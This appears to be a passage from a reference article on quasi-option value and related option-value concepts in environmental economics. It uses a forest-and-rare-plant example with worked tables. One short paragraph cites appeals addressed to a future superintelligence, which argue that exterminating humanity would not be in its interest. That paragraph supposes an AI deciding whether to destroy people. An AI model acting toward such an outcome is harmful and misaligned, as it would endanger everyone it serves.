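# Option value and quasi-option value: preserving species, and humans, for uses not yet known

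## Irreversible decisions, uncertainty and learning

In environmental economics, quasi-option value is the gain from being able to use later information about a thing, provided nobody has destroyed it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, set out the argument for it in 1974, and it has since become a standard economic reason for preserving wild land and its species.

In a typical case, a government owns a remote tract of forest containing a plant that botanists have barely studied and that grows nowhere else. A farming company offers to clear the land. Farmers in the region know what the soil yields and what crops sell for, so the farm's income is fairly easy to predict. The plant's value is hard to predict. It may well be nothing, but it could be enormous. If the company clears the forest, the plant goes extinct, and no later government can bring it back.

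### The usual cost-benefit rule

Governments commonly settle such questions by cost-benefit analysis. Officials put a money value on the good and bad effects of each course of action, add them up, and choose the one with the largest total. This is difficult when effects are uncertain or lie far in the future.

When effects are uncertain, analysts use the expected value. They calculate it by multiplying each value the benefit might take by its probability and adding the results, a method set out in *The Green Book* (2026), the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending. If the plant has one chance in ten of being worth $400 million and nine chances in ten of being worth nothing, its expected value is $40 million. This is the average a government would get if it faced many gambles of this kind, not a prediction of what this plant will bring in.

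People generally prefer to receive benefits sooner and bear costs later, so analysts discount later amounts by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At the 3.5% a year in *The Green Book*, £1,000 that arrives in five years counts as £842 today, which is its present value. The net present value (NPV) of a project is the expected benefits minus costs of acting now rather than never, with later amounts discounted. Under the usual rule, a government goes ahead when the NPV is positive.

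The choice of discount rate matters for species because their benefits may take decades to appear. CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting* gives the example of a policy whose benefits begin only in the fiftieth year. Its net present value is minus £309 at 3.5% and plus £101 at 1.4%, so the rate alone determines whether the policy looks worthwhile. The British government has since cut its headline rate to 3%, the University of York (2026) reports. Applied over the full fifty years, that cut raises the present value of £1,000 received at the end from about £179 to about £228. Some economists doubt that any standard rate suits very long horizons. Randall (1988), in *What Mainstream Economists Have to Say About the Value of Biodiversity*, pointed out that under ordinary discounting, fairly trivial gains today could outweigh the collapse of the planet's living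 systems several centuries from now. The argument about learning is separate from that dispute and holds at any discount rate, although a high rate reduces the sums at stake.

To apply the rule to the tract with invented figures, suppose the farm would earn $20 million over the next ten years and $60 million after that, both in present value. The standing forest would earn $5 million from visitors over the ten years, and after that its only value would be the plant's expected $40 million. Clearing is worth $80 million and preserving $45 million, so the NPV of clearing is $35 million and the government lets the company in. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a cost-benefit analysis handbook from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes the same choice between a forest of uncertain worth and a farm of known worth, and notes that most cost-benefit studies would decide it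 this way.

### Where the rule goes wrong

That comparison leaves out the government's option to keep the forest standing for ten years, pay chemists and botanists to study the plant, and then decide. If the plant proves valuable, the forest stays, and if it proves worthless, the company clears the land and farms it from then on.

| Course | Next ten years | Afterwards | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
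| Clear now | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Preserve for good | 5 | 0.1 × 400 = 40 | 45 |
| Wait, study, then decide | 5 | 0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 60 = 94 | 99 |

Waiting costs $15 million in farm income, net of the money from visitors, but it is still the best of the three options. The plant is no more promising than before. Nine times in ten, the study finds nothing and the forest is cleared a decade late. The delay is worthwhile because it lets the government keep the forest if the study shows it is worth keeping, and farm the land otherwise. The government need not be risk-averse to choose it. As the OECD stresses, the decision still rests on expected values, and the only change is that postponement is now an option.

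The usual rule misleads here because the decision combines irreversibility, uncertainty and the prospect of learning. If the government could restore the forest and its plant at no cost, it could farm at once and switch back if the laboratory found that the plant was valuable. That plan would be worth 114, more than waiting. If the government already knew what the plant was worth, it would have nothing to learn and could pick the best plan today. If no study could ever determine the plant's value, a government that waited would face the same gamble in ten years, clear the land anyway, and end up with 65 instead of 80.

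Waiting is worth $65 million without any news and $99 million with news. The $34 million difference is the tract's quasi-option value. Many economists call this gain "option value", but the longer name distinguishes it from an older quantity that Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964.

Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, judge irreversibility by whether people can cheaply alter a decision's consequences, since in one sense nobody can take back any decision. A manufacturer who makes too many shoes this month can make fewer the next. A manufacturer who builds too large a factory is stuck with it, but the mistake hardly affects the rest of the economy. Their example of a loss that society would notice is the geysers of Yellowstone National Park, which could supply heat for power stations. Congress can repeal the park's protection at any time, but drawing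 off the hot water would eventually lower the underground pressure until the geysers stopped, and no engineer could restart them. Only preservation therefore leaves the country able to change its mind.

Most real decisions lie somewhere between fully reversible and fully irreversible. A cleared forest may grow back as a secondary forest that looks much like the old one but has a different ecology, and in alpine or arctic country the recovery could take centuries. For practical purposes, a decision counts as irreversible when undoing it is possible but ruinously expensive. Extinction cannot yet be undone at all, though the OECD allows that people may one day recreate lost species.

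Fisher and Krutilla also give a reason for caution that does not depend on learning. Technical progress lets an economy produce more manufactured goods but no more wilderness, so wild land is likely to become more valuable relative to what people could make from it. An appraiser who expects this can include it in the forecast, and the ordinary rule then works well enough. Future information is harder to handle because the appraiser cannot predict what it will be and can only leave room to act on it. Hanemann (1988), in *Economics and the Preservation of Biodiversity*, concludes that decision makers who ignore the value of future information will systematically undervalue conservation programmes and other policies that keep options open.

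Official guidance partly reflects this point. In *The Green Book*, the Treasury recommends real options analysis for projects that are uncertain or hard to reverse, in which planners build in some flexibility and use it as they learn more. It also warns that the method usually requires probabilities for each scenario, and that these can make the answer look more accurate than it is. This warning fully applies to the tract, because everything in the table depends on the one chance in ten, and there is very little evidence for such a number when nobody has studied the plant.

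### Why species became the standard case

Species fit the three conditions unusually well, as Fisher and Krutilla explain. On irreversibility, they compare the death of one animal with the loss of the last viable breeding pair. The population replaces a single animal, but losing the last pair also destroys the genetic information needed to rebuild the species, as if an industry had lost both its machines and every drawing of how to make them.

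The uncertainty was extreme. They wrote that most threatened species were still undiscovered and lived in tropical moist forests, where farmers and fuel-wood cutters were clearing 1% to 2% of the total area each year. In *Commodity, Amenity, and Morality*, the philosopher Norton (1988) reported that scientists had named roughly 15% of the species on Earth and had only rudimentary knowledge of how a few of these live. He thought "uncertainty" was an understatement, and proposed the "boggle" as a unit for the amount an economist encounters when asking a biologist about species.

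Fisher and Krutilla cite an estimate that as many as a million species, out of 5 to 10 million, would disappear by 2000, but they call such figures highly conjectural. Recorded extinctions have been far fewer, though the record omits species that died out before anyone described them.

Fisher and Krutilla suggest that unknown species might provide a cure for some form of cancer, a liquid hydrocarbon to replace petroleum, or a perennial corn. The corn example had some basis, because botanists had recently found a wild grass related to maize in a remote, mountainous part of Mexico that was slated for development. Farmers have to replant ordinary maize every year, but the wild grass regrows on its own. If breeders could cross the two and keep this trait, growers would save the yearly cost of seed and of preparing the ground. In the United States, that cost was about $150 a hectare on some 28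 million hectares, or around $4 billion a year.

Fisher and Krutilla acknowledge that this number, too, is highly conjectural. A perennial crop might yield less than the best hybrids and need more weedkiller and pesticide, although it would probably also reduce soil erosion. The bigger problem is that the grass is a hand-picked example, since botanists had already found it and its kinship with one of the world's main crops immediately suggested a possible use. The example shows that a nondescript plant can matter a great deal, but not how often one does, and the expected value of an unstudied species depends on that frequency.

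The prospect of learning was the easiest of the three conditions to meet. Botanists were still cataloguing species and chemists were still testing them. Fisher and Krutilla thought it clear that people would learn about a species' useful properties from this research rather than from ploughing up its habitat. If anything, they added, the research depends on the habitat surviving.

### Known uses, value for its own sake, and uses nobody has found

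People give several quite different reasons for keeping a species, and quasi-option value covers only one of them.

Some species have known uses. Tanners buy alligator hides, and birdwatchers travel to see eagles. Many species also help to keep soils fertile and water clean, though ecologists can seldom say how much any one contributes. An appraiser can count these uses as benefits, however roughly, and apply the ordinary rule, but the result does not always favour the species. Ehrenfeld (1988), in *Why Put a Value on Biodiversity?*, recalls a 1973 paper in which the mathematician Colin Clark asked whether whalers would do better to let the blue whale recover and then take a steady yearly catch. Clark found that killing every remaining whale as fast as possible and investing the profits in growth industries would pay more. He wanted to show where a purely commercial case for conservation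 can lead, not to recommend the killing.

Other people hold that a species is worth keeping for its own sake. The biologist Ehrenfeld writes, "For biological diversity, value *is*." On this view, it is wrong to destroy a species whether or not anyone will ever want it. Economists have a similar concept, existence value, which Randall defines as the satisfaction people get from just knowing that a thing exists, apart from any use they make of it. Unlike the value Ehrenfeld describes, existence value depends on human preferences, but neither depends on anyone discovering a use for the species. Fisher and Krutilla acknowledge that religious and ethical concern for species lies largely outside their framework.

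Norton describes quasi-option value as the value of the possibility that a species people now think useless will become useful because of a future discovery. In Norton's view, the discovery need not be commercial. People may also come to find a species beautiful, or to see a moral importance in it that they had missed. This reason for preservation is provisional, unlike Ehrenfeld's. Suppose the botanists finish their work on the plant in the forest, find nothing, and have no prospect of learning more. The plant's quasi-option value is then zero, and someone who cared about it only as a possible future resource would have no further objection to the farm.

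A few writers have addressed the same kind of reasoning to a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in practically every field. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2017) argues that exterminating humanity would not be in the AI's interest. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) puts the option value of sparing humanity first among its arguments. In that letter, humans are like the plant in the forest, and the AI is like the landowner who might later discover a use for it.

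## Quasi-option value: the Arrow–Fisher and Henry argument

The forest example used invented figures, and with other figures the government would have done better to clear the land at once. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher in the United States and Henry in France made the reasoning exact. They proved that, whatever the figures, the prospect of better information can raise the value of waiting before an irreversible step but can never lower it. The value of going ahead at once stays the same.

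### The papers of 1974

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, started from a complaint by Allen Kneese, who had reviewed studies of pollution damage and found that they treated the damage as certain when it was a matter of probability. They concluded that when an activity has environmental costs, uncertainty in certain important cases reduces the activity's net benefits, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it to some extent. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describes the case they examined as a wilderness that nobody could restore after development and whose value people would come to know better over time.

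Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, took the example of planners deciding whether to destroy public forests to build a ring road around Paris. Henry proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions more often than is best. Such a planner would weigh the road's benefits against a single average figure for the forests' future worth, and would be too ready to cut them down. Henry called this the "irreversibility effect" and also tried to assess its size.

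Henry's other 1974 article, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, uses Weisbrod's older term in its title. The road example was typical of how Henry worked. *Man of Merit*, Linnemer's (2026) study of his career, describes a decade in which he wrote theoretical papers alongside detailed case studies of environmental decisions, before he turned to advising and institutional reform from the early 1980s.

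The error Henry identified is easy to make. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that replacing uncertain benefits with their expected value may look irrational, but says this has not stopped "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author". The substitution is a mistake in cases like the forest, where an irreversible step today would prevent people from acting on what they learn later.

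### A model with two periods

Most later writers present the argument in notation that Michael Hanemann devised in 1983. Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) uses it to describe a planner who controls a tract of wild land over two periods, now and later.

In the first period the planner chooses d₁, the share of the tract to develop, where 0 means none and 1 means all. In the second period the planner chooses d₂, the further share to develop. Development is permanent, so if d₁ is 1 there is nothing left to decide, whereas if d₁ is 0 the planner can still develop or preserve the land later.

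Fisher and Hanemann also assume that each hectare developed adds the same benefit. If the first hectare is worth developing, so is the last, so the planner develops either the whole tract or none of it. This assumption keeps the proof short, but the result is less clear-cut when developing only part of the tract could be best.

The planner knows the first-period benefit, B₁(d₁), which covers everything the land yields in its chosen state, such as crops from a farm or visitors' fees from a forest. The second-period benefit is B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), where θ (theta) stands for whatever nobody knows today, such as whether a plant on the tract contains a useful drug.

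Between the two periods, everyone learns θ. Fisher and Hanemann stress the assumption that they learn it whatever the planner did in the first period. For example, chemists who study a specimen of the plant will get the same answer whether or not a farmer has since ploughed up its habitat. A planner who developed the land therefore also learns θ, but can no longer act on it.

The value of developing now is

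V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

where E means the expected value. The value of waiting depends on whether news will come. With learning, it is

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

and without learning, it is

V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

where max means the larger of the two amounts in the braces. These two formulas contain the same quantities and differ only in the order of the steps. A planner who will learn θ can choose the better use of the land in each possible case, so the formula picks the larger amount first and then takes the average. A planner who will learn nothing has to make one choice for all cases, so the formula takes the averages first and then picks the larger. Quasi-option value (QOV) is the difference, V̂(0) − V∗(0).

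### The model with numbers

Suppose that developing the tract pays $50 million now and $60 million later. Preserving it pays $20 million now. Later, preserving it pays $200 million if the plant proves useful, and nothing otherwise. The probability that the plant proves useful is 0.25. The example ignores discounting.

| Course | Now | Later | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 50 | 60 | 110 |
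| Preserve for good | 20 | 0.25 × 200 = 50 | 70 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then decide | 20 | the larger of 50 and 60 = 60 | 80 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 20 | 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 60 = 95 | 115 |

Under the usual rule, the planner compares only the first two rows. Developing now is worth 40 more than preserving permanently, so the net present value is positive and the planner develops. Considering delay doesn't change this decision if the planner expects no news, because waiting is then worth 80, less than the 110 from developing now. If the planner expects the news, waiting is worth 115 and is the best choice.

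The last three rows all begin with leaving the land alone today. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates them because they are easy to confuse. Preserving for good treats the decision as now or never. Waiting without learning adds the freedom to develop later, and waiting with learning adds new information before that later choice. QOV is the increase from 80 to 115 that comes from learning, which is 35.

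Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, gives a quicker rule for reaching the same decision. Developing now earns 30 more than preserving in the first period, but the planner may regret it. If the plant proves useful, the land will be worth 60 instead of 200, and the planner cannot undo the development. That loss of 140 has a probability of 0.25, so the expected loss is 35. Since the immediate gain of 30 is less than the expected loss, the planner should not develop now.

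In this example the expected loss equals QOV, because a planner with no news would have developed the land later anyway. Graham-Tomasi suggests thinking of QOV as a tax. A planner who ignores the coming news would make the right choice if the authorities charged 35 for developing now, since developing would then be worth 75, less than the 80 from waiting.

A planner who subtracted only the tax of 35 from the net present value of 40 would get 5 and wrongly decide to develop. The net present value also leaves out the simple option value, which is the 10 that the planner gains from being free to develop later even without news. The OECD uses "quasi-option value" for a different amount, the gain from waiting over the better of the two commitments, which is 5 here.

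### Why learning cannot make waiting worse

Suppose two planners have both left the land alone, but only one will see the results of the research on the plant. The other has to settle on a fixed plan, such as developing later. The informed planner can always copy that plan, and will depart from it only when the results show that something else would be worth more. The informed planner therefore does at least as well in every possible case, and so also on average.

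The same reasoning applies if the uninformed planner's fixed plan is to preserve. The informed planner's average is thus at least as high as the better of the two fixed plans, or in symbols

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] ≥ max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies to functions whose graphs bend upward. The average of such a function's values is never less than its value at the average input, because a straight line between two points on the graph never runs below it.

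In the example, the function gives the informed planner's later benefit for each value the preserved forest might have. Up to a forest value of 60, the planner farms and gets 60, so the graph is flat. Above 60, the planner keeps the forest and gets its value, so the graph rises. If the plant is useless, the forest is worth 0 and the planner gets 60. If the plant is useful, the forest is worth 200 and the planner gets 200. A straight line between those two points has a height of 95 at the forest's average value of 50. The graph's height there is 60, and the difference of 35 is QOV.

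QOV is zero if no possible result would change the planner's decision. Suppose a useful plant would make the forest worth 55 instead of 200. The planner would farm the land later whatever the chemists found, so their research would add nothing to the value of waiting.

The argument holds even if nobody expects good news. Graham-Tomasi (1993) applies it to tropical rainforests, where the prospect of better research is a reason to conserve more, even though the research may find that the forests are less valuable than people now believe. A planner who conserves a forest can still develop it if the results are unfavourable, whereas favourable results are of no use once the forest is gone.

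Developing now is worth 110 with or without news, because it leaves no later choice for the news to improve. The prospect of learning can therefore add only to the value of waiting. It may change the planner's best choice from developing to waiting, but never the reverse. Fisher and Hanemann write this as d̂₁ ≤ d₁∗, meaning that the best amount of development today is no greater with learning than without it.

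### The result needs no aversion to risk

The planner, like the government in the forest example, compares expected values throughout, and the proof does not depend on risk aversion. Henry's result about irreversible decisions also holds for a risk-neutral decision-maker. By contrast, Graham-Tomasi (1993) traces option value in Weisbrod's tradition to people's aversion to risk.

In the example, waiting is riskier than developing now. Developing now brings in 110 for certain, while waiting brings in 220 if the plant is useful and 80 if it is not. Three times in four, the planner who waits ends up 30 worse off. A landowner with only one tract and a family to support might sensibly take the 110, but a government that makes many such decisions has more reason to go by the average.

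Fisher and Hanemann point out that the benefits need not be sums of money. If B₁ and B₂ measure the planner's satisfaction with each outcome, they already include any dislike of risk, and learning still cannot reduce the value of waiting. But dislike of risk may change the rest of the comparison between waiting and developing, and a cautious enough planner would develop.

### How the answer changes with the probability

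The planner's choice depends heavily on the 0.25. If p is the probability that the plant proves useful, waiting with learning is worth

20 + 200p + 60(1 − p) = 80 + 140p

Developing now is worth 110 whatever p is. The two choices are worth the same when 140p is 30, or p is about 0.21. If p is lower, the planner should develop now.

| Probability that the plant is useful | Preserve for good | Wait without learning | Wait with learning | QOV | Best choice today |
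|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 0 | Develop |
| 0.10 | 40 | 80 | 94 | 14 | Develop |
| 0.20 | 60 | 80 | 108 | 28 | Develop |
| 0.25 | 70 | 80 | 115 | 35 | Wait |
| 0.30 | 80 | 80 | 122 | 42 | Wait |
| 0.50 | 120 | 120 | 150 | 30 | Wait |
| 1 | 220 | 220 | 220 | 0 | Leave undeveloped |

At a probability of 0.20, QOV is substantial, at 28, but the planner should still develop. A positive QOV is therefore not enough to justify waiting. QOV is largest at 0.30, where a planner who received no new information would be indifferent between the two later uses of the land. It shrinks as either use becomes clearly better, and it is zero when the planner is already certain about the plant.

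Under the usual rule, one would develop at any probability below 0.45, the point at which preserving for good becomes worth 110. The rule is therefore wrong between about 0.21 and 0.45. That range is wide, but its lower end is close to the assumed probability of 0.25, so a small error in that assumption would reverse the decision.

QOV depends on the spread of the plant's possible values as well as their average. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, examined the effect of greater uncertainty about the future consequences of development. Suppose the plant in the example has one chance in a hundred of being worth 5,000, instead of one in four of being worth 200. Its expected value is still 50, so the usual rule gives the same result. But waiting with learning is now worth 20 + 50 + 0.99 × 60, or 129.4, and QOV rises from 35 to 49.4, because the planner gives up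 the farm only in the one case in a hundred where the plant proves valuable. People hope for this kind of rare but large payoff from unstudied species.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the case for waiting runs as follows.

1. Developing the tract now is permanent, while leaving it alone now keeps both uses open.
2. Nobody yet knows which use will be worth more later, and either could turn out better.
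3. News that settles the matter will arrive before the later decision, whether or not anyone develops the tract in the meantime.
4. Whoever controls the tract at that point will be free to act on the news, and will choose the use that is worth more.
5. Waiting is therefore worth more than it would be without the news, and developing now is worth the same as before.
6. With this gain included, waiting is worth more than developing now.
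7. Therefore the planner should wait.

The proof shows that step 5 follows from the first four steps, whatever the figures. Step 6 is a claim about the size of the sums that does not follow from the earlier steps, so someone has to establish it separately for each tract.

The third premise requires the research to be quite accurate. Suppose the study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the plant is useful or not. It will then report that the plant is useful in 35% of cases, and only 57% of those reports will be true. If the planner waits, it is still best to keep the forest after a favourable report and farm after an unfavourable one. But the value of waiting falls to 99 and QOV to 19, so the planner should develop now. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile only if the study is right at least about 94% of the time.

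The fourth premise is easy to overlook because the model has a single planner who lives through both periods and keeps to the plan. A real government would leave the later decision to its successors. If the chance that they would clear the forest despite a favourable report were greater than one in seven, the expected benefit of waiting would fall below its cost of 30, and the present government would do better to clear the land itself.

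### Waiting, preserving and developing

The argument favours waiting, which is different from preserving the land permanently. In the original example, permanent preservation is the worst course, at 70, and a planner who waits has a three-in-four chance of clearing the forest later. The OECD notes more generally that waiting is better than committing to permanent preservation whenever there is some chance that development will later be the better use. A planner who waits can still preserve the land permanently if new information supports it.

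The argument does not rule out irreversible steps. Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", and that the decision maker then balances these against the costs in the ordinary way. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, quote the passage in reply to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had argued the year before that QOV need not be positive. They answer that Freeman had confused QOV with the net benefit of preservation, which is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of developing now. At a probability of 0.10 in the table, QOV is 14, while the net benefit is 94 − 110 = −16. The prospect of learning makes waiting more attractive, but developing now is still better. Fisher and Hanemann accept a separate objection from Freeman about information that people can get only by developing.

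The cost of research can also change which plan is best. Fisher and Hanemann acknowledge in their reply that information is rarely free, and that it is not worth buying if it costs more than it adds to the value of the best available plan. The study raises that value from $110 million (developing now) to $115 million (waiting), so the planner should pay no more than $5 million for it, even though QOV is $35 million.

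Discounting also favours developing now, because the cost of waiting comes early and the benefit late. If later amounts count for less than six-sevenths of their face value, the expected loss of 35 falls below 30 and developing now is better. At 3.5% a year, a gap of five years between the two periods is enough.

Freeman and his critics did agree on how analysts should use QOV. Freeman called it a product of a properly structured analysis, not an input to one. Fisher and Hanemann endorsed this in their reply and added that QOV is not a separate benefit of the land, as existence value is. An analyst who calculates that waiting with learning is worth 115 has already included the chance of finding a useful plant and keeping the forest for it, so adding a QOV of 35 would count that chance twice.

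## Other quantities called option value, and the value of information

Economists have used the name "option value" for three different quantities. Quasi-option value was the second, ten years after the first. The third got the name in the 1990s, when economists applied the theory of share options to investment in factories. The three can differ widely for the same piece of land, and an analyst who confuses them may make the wrong decision.

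### Paying for a park one may never visit

Weisbrod introduced the oldest of the three in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964), arguing that it may be worth subsidising some goods that private firms cannot supply at a profit. One example was a privately owned park with something unique in it, such as the giant trees of Sequoia National Park. Suppose the owner charges every visitor the most that visitor would pay, and still loses money. By the usual standard of efficiency, the park should close. But some people who are not visiting now would pay something to be sure that they could visit later, even though many of them never will. The owner cannot charge them for the chance, because they have it for as long as the park stays open, whether or not they pay. If the visitors' fees and what these people would pay would together cover the park's costs, closing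 it is a mistake.

In *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Reiling and Anderson (1980) reviewed the long argument that followed. They concluded that willingness to pay for such a chance is significant only if people are unsure whether they will want the good, cannot store it and have no close substitute, and if restarting supply would be extremely expensive. This last condition is close to what Arrow and Fisher meant by irreversibility, which helps explain why readers have confused the two ideas.

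Economists soon disagreed about whether Weisbrod had found a new benefit. Millard Long replied in 1967 that "option value is the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". Consumer surplus is the most a person would pay for something minus what they actually pay. Cotton Lindsay answered that people who pay to keep a park open are buying relief from uncertainty, as they do when they buy insurance, and that consumer surplus does not include this relief.

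Later writers settled on three definitions. The expected consumer surplus is a person's average surplus over the possible futures, counting zero for any future in which they do not go. The option price is the most they would pay for guaranteed access if they had to pay the same sum whatever happened. Option value is the option price minus the expected surplus. Long was therefore right that an analyst who has measured the option price should use it instead of the expected surplus, which it already includes. Whether the option price exceeds the expected surplus, as Lindsay believed, depends on the person's attitude to risk and on when they would want to go.

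### Why option value can be negative

In 1971, Charles Cicchetti and A. Myrick Freeman published a proof that option value is positive for anyone who dislikes risk and is unsure whether they will want to visit a site. Analysts normally count only the expected surplus, so the proof implied that they had been undervaluing parks and wild rivers. A year later Richard Schmalensee showed that option value could be positive or negative, and Bishop (1982), in *Option Value: An Exposition and Extension*, also concluded that it may be positive, negative or zero for a risk-averse person.

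An example shows how it becomes negative. A hiker thinks next year is equally likely to be good or bad for her business. In a good year she would travel to the park, and the trip would be worth $300 more to her than it cost. In a bad year she would stay at home. Her expected surplus is half of $300, or $150.

She can buy a pass that guarantees access, but she has to pay for it in both good and bad years. A dollar matters twice as much to her in a bad year, when money is tight. At a price of $100, the pass leaves her $200 better off in a good year and $100 worse off in a bad one. These effects matter equally to her and cancel out, so $100 is the most she would pay. Her option value is 100 − 150, or −$50. It is negative because she dislikes risk and the pass adds to her risk, making her better off when she is already doing well and worse off when she is not.

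The sign of her option value reverses if she holidays abroad in good years and would want the park only in bad ones. She would then pay up to $200 for the pass, and her option value would be $50. If a dollar mattered equally to her in good and bad years, she would pay up to $150 and her option value would be zero.

Robert Anderson (1980), in *A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus*, traced Cicchetti and Freeman's result to two assumptions, one of them unstated. They assumed that a person's income would be the same in every future, and that someone with access to the park would be equally well off whether or not they turned out to want it. The hiker without a pass would then face a one-half chance of a loss equivalent to $300, and the pass would remove that risk entirely. Risk-averse people will pay more than the average loss for complete insurance, so her option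 value must be positive under these assumptions. Anderson accepted the proof but thought its practical significance limited, because very few real projects guarantee anyone the same level of well-being in every future.

Schmalensee recommended that analysts keep using the expected surplus, although it is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Peter Bohm objected in 1975 that nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate it, and preferred to estimate the option price from interviews or sales of access rights. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind had argued that when a government spreads a project's risk over millions of taxpayers, each bears almost none of it, so the government should ignore risk aversion and therefore option value. Schmalensee answered that the benefits of many projects go to a small part of the population.

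Reiling and Anderson were inclined to leave option value out of cost-benefit studies because they doubted that anyone could determine even its sign. They also pointed out that if people will pay for the chance to use a wild river, others may pay for the chance to use the electricity from a dam on it. The OECD reports that, on plausible assumptions about people's preferences, leaving out option value does not seem to cause major errors.

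These difficulties do not affect quasi-option value (QOV), which, unlike the hiker's option value, does not depend on risk aversion. Her option value would be the same even if she learned nothing before next year.

### What a now-or-never comparison leaves out

In the running example, with a one-in-four chance of a useful plant, developing now is worth $110 million, preserving for good $70 million, waiting without news $80 million, and waiting with news $115 million. The net present value (NPV) of developing is $40 million, the first figure minus the second.

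Comparing only those two leaves out the 10 that the planner gains from being free to develop later even without new information, which Traeger named the simple option value. A planner who decides against developing today therefore gives up 30 rather than 40.

Adding QOV, the 35 that comes from the news, brings the value of leaving the land alone from 70 up to 115. Developing now is worth the same 70 plus the NPV of 40. Since both totals start from 70, the planner only has to compare what is added to it. This gives Traeger's rule, which is to act now only if

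NPV > QOV + simple option value

In the example 40 is less than 45, so the planner should wait. Neither quantity is large enough to justify waiting without the other.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), define real option value differently, as the net gain from being able to postpone a decision and learn, compared with a now-or-never choice. A planner who can postpone gets 115, and one who has to choose now or never gets 110, so the real option value is 5. It can't be negative, because a planner who can postpone can also decide now.

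Their standard illustration is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an NPV of $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the opportunity is worth about $773 today, so the real option value is $173.

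*Investment Under Uncertainty* compares the firm's position to a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Someone who uses the right today gets the share but gives up the chance to see where its price goes. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) equates real option value with what traders call the option's time value, which is the option's value minus what its holder could make by using it immediately. The same paper calculates the factory's QOV as $227. A firm that waited but learned nothing would still build next year. Building then is worth $545 today, so the simple option value is $545. The QOV and the simple option value together exceed the NPV of $600, so the firm should wait. Dixit and Pindyck's method gives the same answer.

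The forest example shows how the quantities change with the probability that the plant is useful.

| Probability | NPV | QOV | Simple option value | QOV + simple option value | Real option value | Best choice today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 70 | 14 | 40 | 54 | 0 | Develop |
| 0.20 | 50 | 28 | 20 | 48 | 0 | Develop |
| 0.25 | 40 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 5 | Wait |
| 0.30 | 30 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 12 | Wait |
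| 0.45 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 33 | 33 | Wait |
| 0.50 | −10 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | Wait |

Real option value is easier to use as a decision rule, because the planner should wait whenever it is positive. If it is zero, the planner uses the NPV to choose between developing now and never developing. Traeger prefers QOV and simple option value for explaining a decision, because they separate what the planner gains by learning from what waiting would be worth without learning.

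*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* is more critical of QOV and argues that analysts should use real option value instead. One of its objections is that QOV does not depend on what the project would earn today. If the farm's first-period income doubled from 50 to 100, developing now would be worth 160 and waiting would no longer be justified, but QOV would still be 35. This is a fair objection to using QOV alone, but it does not apply to Traeger's rule, which compares QOV with the NPV, because the extra income raises the NPV.

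### Fisher's claim that the two traditions coincide

Anthony Fisher tried to show that QOV and real option value are the same thing. He hoped this would give environmental economists "license" to borrow from the much larger literature on investment and finance. The planner's freedom to postpone and the information that arrives later each have value only because of the other, so the two measures seemed to describe the same gain.

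*The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2005) identifies the mistake in the algebra. In the forest example, developing at once is worth 110. Waiting is worth 115 to a planner who expects news and 80 to one who does not. Fisher's formula amounts to subtracting 80 from 115, which gives 35, as if both planners waited. But the planner who expects no news would develop at once and get 110, so the true difference is 5.

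Mensink and Requate split real option value into QOV and what they call the pure postponement value, the gain or loss from delay when nothing is learned. Here the pure postponement value is 80 − 110, or −30, and adding it to the QOV of 35 gives a real option value of 5. Fisher conceded in 2005 that real option value and QOV are equal only in special cases.

Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, offered a partial defence. Fisher may have assumed that the planner would leave the land alone even without news, in which case the subtraction is correct. The last two rows of the table show this. At 0.50, preserving the land permanently is already better than developing it, and both measures are 30. At 0.45, the planner is indifferent, and both are 33. The measures differ at the lower probabilities, where a planner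 who ignored the coming news would develop the land at once. Those are also the cases in which QOV could change the decision, so the error matters most where people would want to use the result.

The confusion persists. The OECD cites Traeger's proof that the two quantities are distinct, but its chapter on QOV concludes that economists came to recognise them as the same. The chapter uses "QOV" for the real option value, which is 5 in the forest example. Readers therefore have to check which subtraction produced any published "quasi-option value".

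### QOV as a conditional value of information

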